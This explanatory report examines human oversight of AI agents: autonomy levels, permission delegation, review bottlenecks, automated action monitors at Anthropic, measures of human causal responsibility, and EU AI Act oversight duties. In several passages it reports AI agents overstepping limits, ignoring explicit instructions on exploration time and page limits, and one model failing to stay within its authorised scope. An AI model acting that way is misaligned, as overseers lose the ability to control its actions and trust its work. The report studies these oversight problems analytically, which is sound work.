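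The researchers required each research agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing, to prevent hasty choices. But they let another AI agent waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. One research agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

Giving the critic the right to stop the work might have helped, but it could also have blocked good research. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the critics recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. Before giving a critic this right, an organisation would have to test it on good papers as well as poor ones.

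An early human decision might have been more useful than repeated reviews at the end. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. A researcher who read the log at that point could have sent the agent back to its original question while there was still time to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a checkpoint.

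The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. Repeating one project with a different AI model and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### What makes an approval substantive

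Zheng and colleagues argue that an approval is substantive only if the person giving it can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise the approval may become ceremonial. The person may then be blamed for a result they could not control, a problem discussed in the next section.

Evidence is of little use to someone without time to read it. Suppose an agent changes 4,000 lines of a payroll program overnight. A manager with ten minutes to review the changes would have to check 400 lines a minute. She could judge whether the agent's summary sounds sensible, but the agent wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. An explanation or a confidence score from the AI may not help either, as in the experiments on mixed teams.

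The order in which a review lists problems also matters. In the research experiment, the AI reviews mentioned many of the flaws that the human experts considered most damaging, but listed them among minor complaints. A manager who receives thirty objections in no particular order may still miss the one that should stop the work.

A manager may also have the right to refuse an agent's work but find the consequences of refusing too serious. If rejecting the new payroll program means nobody gets paid on Friday, she will probably approve it. Her employer can make refusal easier by keeping the old program running until she has decided, or by having the agent submit its changes in small parts that she can reject separately. Zheng and colleagues also include the option to defer a decision, with a recorded reason, until more evidence is available.

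Asking people for approval more often doesn't necessarily give them more control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. It recommends "cognitive friction", which means deliberately making an approval take more thought, for example by requiring a written reason. The system would add friction when it is uncertain or something unexpected happens, and let routine steps through.

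### Setting an agent's scope

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent's scope by the role left to its user. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. A developer can therefore give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before every action.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do while the agent works |
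|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything, since the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or reject certain actions and help when the agent is stuck |
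| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

An observer of a level 5 agent can still stop it but can no longer redirect it. If the agent uses the wrong year's figures, the observer can't tell it to use the right ones, and must either let the mistake stand or shut the agent down entirely. The observer is therefore likely to tolerate many mistakes before shutting it down.

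Feng and colleagues identify rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. They also question whether an agent can reliably tell which actions are serious enough to need approval. They argue that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a simple approval is all that separates it from a harmful result.

One proposal is for an independent body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after, for example, adding a tool that can change a database. To determine the level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then gradually add human help until it succeeded often enough.

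This test fits poorly with their definition. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would succeed only with a lot of help, so it would get a low level even though its developer built it to run unsupervised. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but a buyer also has to know how much it will do without asking.

Other researchers have begun to use the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to rate the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The names can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the levels with an older scale based on the AI's role, in which the "consultant" is an AI that takes a substantial part only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng's scheme the consultant is the person.

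*Intelligent AI Delegation* bases an agent's permissions on how much harm a failure at the task would do, whether someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. An agent can have standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it gets access only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval if necessary.

For example, an agent that arranges business trips could compare hotels freely but would need approval for each non-refundable ticket. If it asked a second agent to find hotels, it could pass on the travel dates but not the company's credit card, because an agent may hand over only the permissions that the smaller task requires. Because the first agent may be unable to judge whether the second is trustworthy, the framework suggests separate rules on which permissions an agent may grant, and an outside check in such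 cases.

In a long chain of agents, it can be unclear when an agent should return to the person who started the work. The framework proposes fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the person to renew its authority. The agent's acceptance of liability would mean little unless a company took responsibility for the agent.

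The framework also recommends dividing a task until someone can verify each part. This suits software with good tests but is harder to apply to open-ended research. In the experiment on unpublished papers, the agents could check that their programs ran and their results were reproducible, but those checks did not show that the agents had answered the question.

The trips agent needs no approval to compare hotels but needs it to buy a ticket, so a single autonomy level would describe it badly. But the traveller couldn't tell from a list of permissions whether she can edit the itinerary or only reject it. A designer could use the delegation framework to decide which actions need a person, and Feng's levels to decide what that person can do. Neither scheme comes with evidence that it improves results. *AESP* (2026), which describes a system for controlling payments by AI agents, calls the delegation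 framework conceptual and matches its parts to working mechanisms.

Assigning an agent a scope doesn't guarantee that it will stay within it. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The agents writing research papers also ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to explore. Designers therefore have good reason to enforce important limits through access rights that the agent can't change, as well as state them in its instructions.

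### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

If a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it, an AI that writes instantly can make the process at most five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

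He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed this process at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is added. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

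After ten months, the company had come close to its target, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
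| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares don't show how much the total grew. If the shares and the count of pull requests start from the same period, then for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number they let through without any review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

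The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that most of the extra work got little attention, although a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are rough measures that can miss security flaws, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so other firms may get different results.

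When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from that review to completion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

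*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, contributions from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends the reverse, supervising members more closely until they have earned trust.

Late in the study, the company that He and colleagues followed also began letting automated systems approve some changes. In the mapping's terms, using an AI reviewer changes who performs the activity, while accepting its approval changes who has authority. A company can use an AI reviewer without letting it approve changes. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and to monitor which parts of their code people no longer read.

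### Supervising work that Claude "leads"

According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale used, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, an AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

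Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so the 26% is the company's estimate of its own work. It measures who does the work, not how well anyone supervises it. Someone who approves every result without reading it could count as supervising, just like someone who reads them all.

Even when an AI leads, people can still make the important decision of which problem to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from carrying out a task someone else has specified, to designing their own approach to a goal, to choosing which problems are worth working on. An agent that starts from a person's general instruction may design the approach to a problem the person has chosen. At the top of Epoch AI's scale, the AI would choose the problem too.

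In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it went ahead. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these a week reached a person.

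In practice, software therefore makes most of the decisions to stop an agent. People could hardly make them all, since a billion decisions at one minute each would take more than 8,000 people a full working year. Human control depends on whether the monitors select the right 50 cases. A low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic could find out more by having people examine a random sample of the transcripts the monitors did not flag.

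Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to its systems and data comparable to employees' access, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This would give them the evidence to judge how the agents are supervised, but Anthropic would have to decide separately whether the evaluators may halt any of the work.

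## Measuring one member's share of control and assigning responsibility

A manager who signs off an AI agent's work may have read all of it or only the agent's summary, and the signature looks the same either way. Measuring how much she controlled the result requires separating her contribution from the agent's. Researchers have proposed measures for this, some for a single event and some for a long series of decisions. They measure influence on the outcome, which is only part of what a court or an employer considers when deciding whom to blame.

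### Measuring responsibility for a single event

Suppose three engineers decide by majority vote whether to release a program. If the vote is 2–1 in favour, either supporter could have stopped the release by voting against it. If the vote is 3–0, no single engineer could have stopped it, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this problem by counting how far each member was from being decisive. A member's degree of responsibility is

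1/(*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the member's action to decide the outcome. Someone whose action was not a cause of the outcome gets 0.

| Vote | Member | *N* | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | Each supporter | 0 | 1 |
| 2–1 | The opponent | Not a cause | 0 |
| 3–0 | Each supporter | 1 | 1/2 |

In the unanimous vote, one colleague would have to switch sides before another engineer's vote became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 2 in the engineers' first vote and 1.5 in their unanimous one, so a company couldn't use them directly to divide a bill for damages.

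The arithmetic is the same if one of the voters is a machine. If an AI agent proposes a release and a manager has to approve it, the release needs both of them, so each has a degree of 1. The manager's degree is 1 even if she approves everything without reading it.

A member's degree of responsibility also falls when someone else is ready to do the same thing. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Her degree is only 1/2 because Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle, and Billy's degree is 0. Similarly, the degree of an operator who wrongly shut a valve could be halved if a faulty computer was about to shut it anyway, though few employers would halve the blame for that reason.

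Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility he should have expected.

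Suppose that, given what the manager knows, a release has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. If it does contain one, her responsibility for the harm is 1, but her degree of blame is 0.02. However, courts often consider what someone should have known. If test results on her desk put the chance of an error at 60%, her degree of blame on that basis is 0.6.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that it leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that it leaves out how good or bad the outcomes are.

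### Measuring a causal share over many decisions

Counting changes works only once the actions and the outcome are known, so it is little help to a designer who is comparing systems that nobody has used yet. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead measure a person's average contribution over many decisions. Their formula is

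causal share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the action the team finally takes, and *Y* stands for everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows all the machine's variables. The share is 0 if those variables completely determine the action, and 1 if they give no information about it.

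Suppose an AI system advises a loan officer to accept or reject applications, and gives each kind of advice equally often. The officer reverses 5% of its advice at random. Half of the final decisions are still acceptances, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice can predict each decision with 95% certainty, which leaves

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

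The officer's causal share is therefore about 0.29. It is much larger than 5% because entropy rises steeply when an almost certain result becomes slightly less certain.

A causal share doesn't measure whether the person improved the decisions. If the system's advice is right 90% of the time, random reversals reduce accuracy to 86%. An officer who reversed the same number of cases, but only where the system was wrong, would raise accuracy to 95%. Her share would also be 0.29 if the system's mistakes were evenly divided between acceptances and rejections and the ones she would catch couldn't be predicted from its data.

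Extreme cases give stranger results. An officer who always did the opposite of what the system advised would have a share of 0, because the advice would predict every decision. Suppose instead that the system recommended accepting every application and the officer rejected one in a thousand. If nothing else in the system's data predicted the rejections, her share would be 1, because what little variation there was in the outcomes would all come from her.

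By Douer and Meyer's measure, a person who never needs to use her veto also has a share of 0. The safety driver of an automated car may be alert and able to brake, but if the car never makes a serious mistake, its own variables determine everything that happens. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on what a person could have prevented, so a manager whose approval is necessary has a degree of responsibility of 1 for every release she approves. Douer and Meyer's depends on how much the outcomes varied because of her, so her share is 0 if she approves everything the agent proposes.

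A low share of control is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is useless. Planted errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a basis for paying reviewers, would be a better test because they show what a person does when the machine is wrong.

### Why the human share can be low in a weapon system

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or a non-target. A person then decides whether to engage the object and can overrule either classification. The person and the machine observe different features of the object, and the person knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of its classifications.

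Ability in this model is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects. With a neutral threshold, an observer with an ability of 1 classifies 69% of objects correctly, and one with an ability of 2.3 classifies 87%. The next table gives the person's share when a fifth of the objects are targets and the person and the designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is.

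| Machine's ability compared with the person's | Person's causal share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both are poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both are good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The person makes the final decision about every object but often has only a small share of control over the result. A sensible person nearly always follows the advice of a much better-informed machine, so the machine's classification predicts the decision. In economists' terms, the machine has most of the real authority.

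The person's share rises if the person and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. When the machine is three times as able as the person, the person's share is below 10% if both use similar thresholds, but 40–50% if one threshold is more than ten times the other. For example, an operator who worries much more about hitting civilians than the designers did has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

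Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a "human in the loop" can be misleading. US policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and British policy promises human control of weapons. In their view, a system can comply with both policies and still leave its operator with little influence.

This conclusion follows from the model, but a low share isn't necessarily a fault, because the person in the model is already making the best possible decisions. A less accurate machine would increase the person's share but lead to more wrong engagements. Giving the person information that the machine lacks would increase their share and improve the decisions.

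The model also leaves out time. It gives the same share to a person who has to approve each engagement and to one who can only stop an engagement that would otherwise go ahead. When the person is slow or distracted, the engagement is held up in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts. (The paper misprints one term of the formula for two-way decisions. The formula should be [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)]/*H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's choice.) They gave 60 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. Each student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a coloured light showed the output of a classification system.

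Students had either a poor or a good ability to tell good items from defective ones, depending on how much the heights of the two kinds overlapped. Every student worked with both a poor system and a good one. In a second experiment, 30 students with poor ability used two good systems. One gave each kind of mistake the same weight as the students' pay did. The other missed almost no defective items but wrongly flagged 65% of the good ones.

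| Student's ability | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

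The theoretical and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model predicted well where people would contribute more or less. The values can still differ, since adding 30 points to every measured share would leave the correlation unchanged. When students with poor ability used a good system that shared their priorities, their measured share was more than 30 points above the prediction in both experiments.

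Those students took more control than they should have. In the first experiment, their ability with the good system's help was 2.0, while the system's own was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating themselves. Carelessness could also have contributed, because random reversals count as human control in this measure.

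Students' sense of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share. But further analysis suggests that this sense depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had contributed. If the same is true at work, an employee's impression of being in control is a poor substitute for a record of what happened.

The students also rated how far another person using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. In the first experiment, those with poor ability and a good system gave an average rating of 4.3 for the other person's responsibility and 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers before comparing them, and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But the rescaling removes the difference in level, and the two questions differed. The students may have thought that someone can contribute little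 and still be responsible.

Both experiments used a simple task with immediate feedback, which many jobs lack, and most of the participants were engineering students.

### Judging one decision after the fact

A causal share averaged over many decisions can't show who was at fault in any one of them. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and something goes wrong.

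They propose two figures for a single decision. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the best judgement based on all the available information with the judgements supported by the machine's information alone and by the person's alone. If the machine's information alone would have supported the same judgement as all the information together, the person's figure is 0.

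The second estimates how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew at the time. If *U* is the expected value of an option, the figure is

exp(*U* of the chosen option − *U* of the best option).

Suppose checking a fraud alert takes 1 unit of staff time and missing a fraud causes a loss equal to 20 units. If an employee has good reason to put the chance of fraud at 2%, ignoring the alert loses 0.4 units on average, while checking it takes 1. Ignoring it is the better choice and scores 1, even if this alert later turns out to be genuine. If the chance is 10%, ignoring the alert loses 2 units on average, and the score falls to about 0.37.

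This is fairer than judging the employee by the result, but the score depends on the units used for the costs. Expressing the same costs as 10 and 200 would reduce the second score from 0.37 to less than 0.0001. Investigators would have to agree on a scale and on the cost of a missed fraud before the score meant much.

### Blame, ability and the moral crumple zone

Flemisch's rule for dividing control is that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. The loan officer may have the authority to reject any of the system's advice, but her ability to check it depends partly on time. If she receives 300 applications in an eight-hour day and needs ten minutes to check each one, she can check 48 of them, or 16%. Holding her responsible for all 300 would break the rule, so the bank would have to give her fewer applications or hold her responsible for fewer.

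Causal share can't replace this check on her ability. An officer who has no time to read the applications and one who has time but doesn't bother may both approve everything the system recommends. Both then have a share of 0, but only the second neglected her job, because the first could not have done better.

People may still blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these cases the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

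A column in The Observer puts the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber car in this position, but Cummings attributed the crash of Air France flight 447 to pilot error. Both descriptions can be partly right, since the crew may have made mistakes that better training or a clearer cockpit would have prevented. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere.

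### How people assign responsibility in mixed teams

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign responsibility when they don't know which member of a team made a mistake. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the employee was fully responsible. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

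| Experiment | Employee | Mistake | Score with an AI | Score with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |

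(The paper's overview gives 65.59 for the score of 64.6 in the second experiment, but its other statistics fit 64.59.)

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the employee when the other member was an AI, by 7 to about 13 points. The difference was about as large for a filing error as for falsified information. The first experiment gave the weakest result (*p* = 0.036). Participants there were less willing to blame an AI than a colleague, but even with an AI they put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves.

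Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, and in the second experiment this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of average difference. Neither threats to participants' self-worth nor beliefs about whether the AI had a mind explained the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, so participants may have described the AI as constrained partly to justify their earlier answers.

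The results fit Elish's account, but they don't establish that people blame operators unfairly. Participants could divide responsibility only between the employee and the other team member. Someone who thought the bank's managers or the AI's developer were responsible couldn't say so, and may have moved the slider towards the human as the nearest substitute. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, since the scenarios gave no reason to blame either member. However, a participant could reasonably think that only a person can owe a duty to loan applicants.

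The experiments also used imagined cases in a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister them. Participants knew nothing about how well the AI worked, whereas the students in Douer and Meyer's study saw how well their system performed and felt they had contributed less when it performed well. A bank can therefore give a fairer account of a mistake if it records how reliable the system was and what its officers had time to check.

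### What meaningful human control requires

The demand for "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer describe its aim as ensuring that commanders and operators have enough information to make conscious decisions and can intervene when necessary. In a well-known example, an operator sits in a closed room and authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every shot, but the control isn't meaningful because the light is the only information the operator has.

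In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of a system. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

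Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. When a car's automatic emergency brake stops for a pedestrian before the driver can react, the driver's causal share is 0. But the brake could still meet both conditions, because it responds to a good reason for stopping and its designers can understand and answer for how it works. Douer and Meyer, by contrast, assume that meaningful control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. Their measure is useful for judging whether an operator contributes anything, while the philosophers' conditions also cover people who made their decisions long before the system acted.

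A loan system that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnic group fails the tracking condition, even if an officer signs each rejection. Tracing means looking for anyone in the chain who understood the system and had a duty to prevent the problem. That could be the officer, the developer, or the manager who set the officer's workload. The slider in the 2026 experiments included neither the developer nor the manager.

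### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used to assess loan or job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) also lists duties to inform individuals about the use of AI and to inform or consult workers.

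These duties are closer to Flemisch's rule than to a measure of causal share. They concern what overseers know and what they are able and allowed to do, and they set no minimum for how often people must overrule the machine. That is sensible, because overseers could meet a quota by reversing decisions at random. But the articles also don't specify how many minutes an officer needs for each application, so a bank has to work out for itself whether she can do the job at 300 applications a day.

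The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include both oversight articles.

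The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Douer and Meyer point out that an organisation can seem to comply by adding an employee who bases nearly every decision on the system's output. A bank could plant errors in the system's recommendations during a normal working day to check whether its officers do more than follow them.
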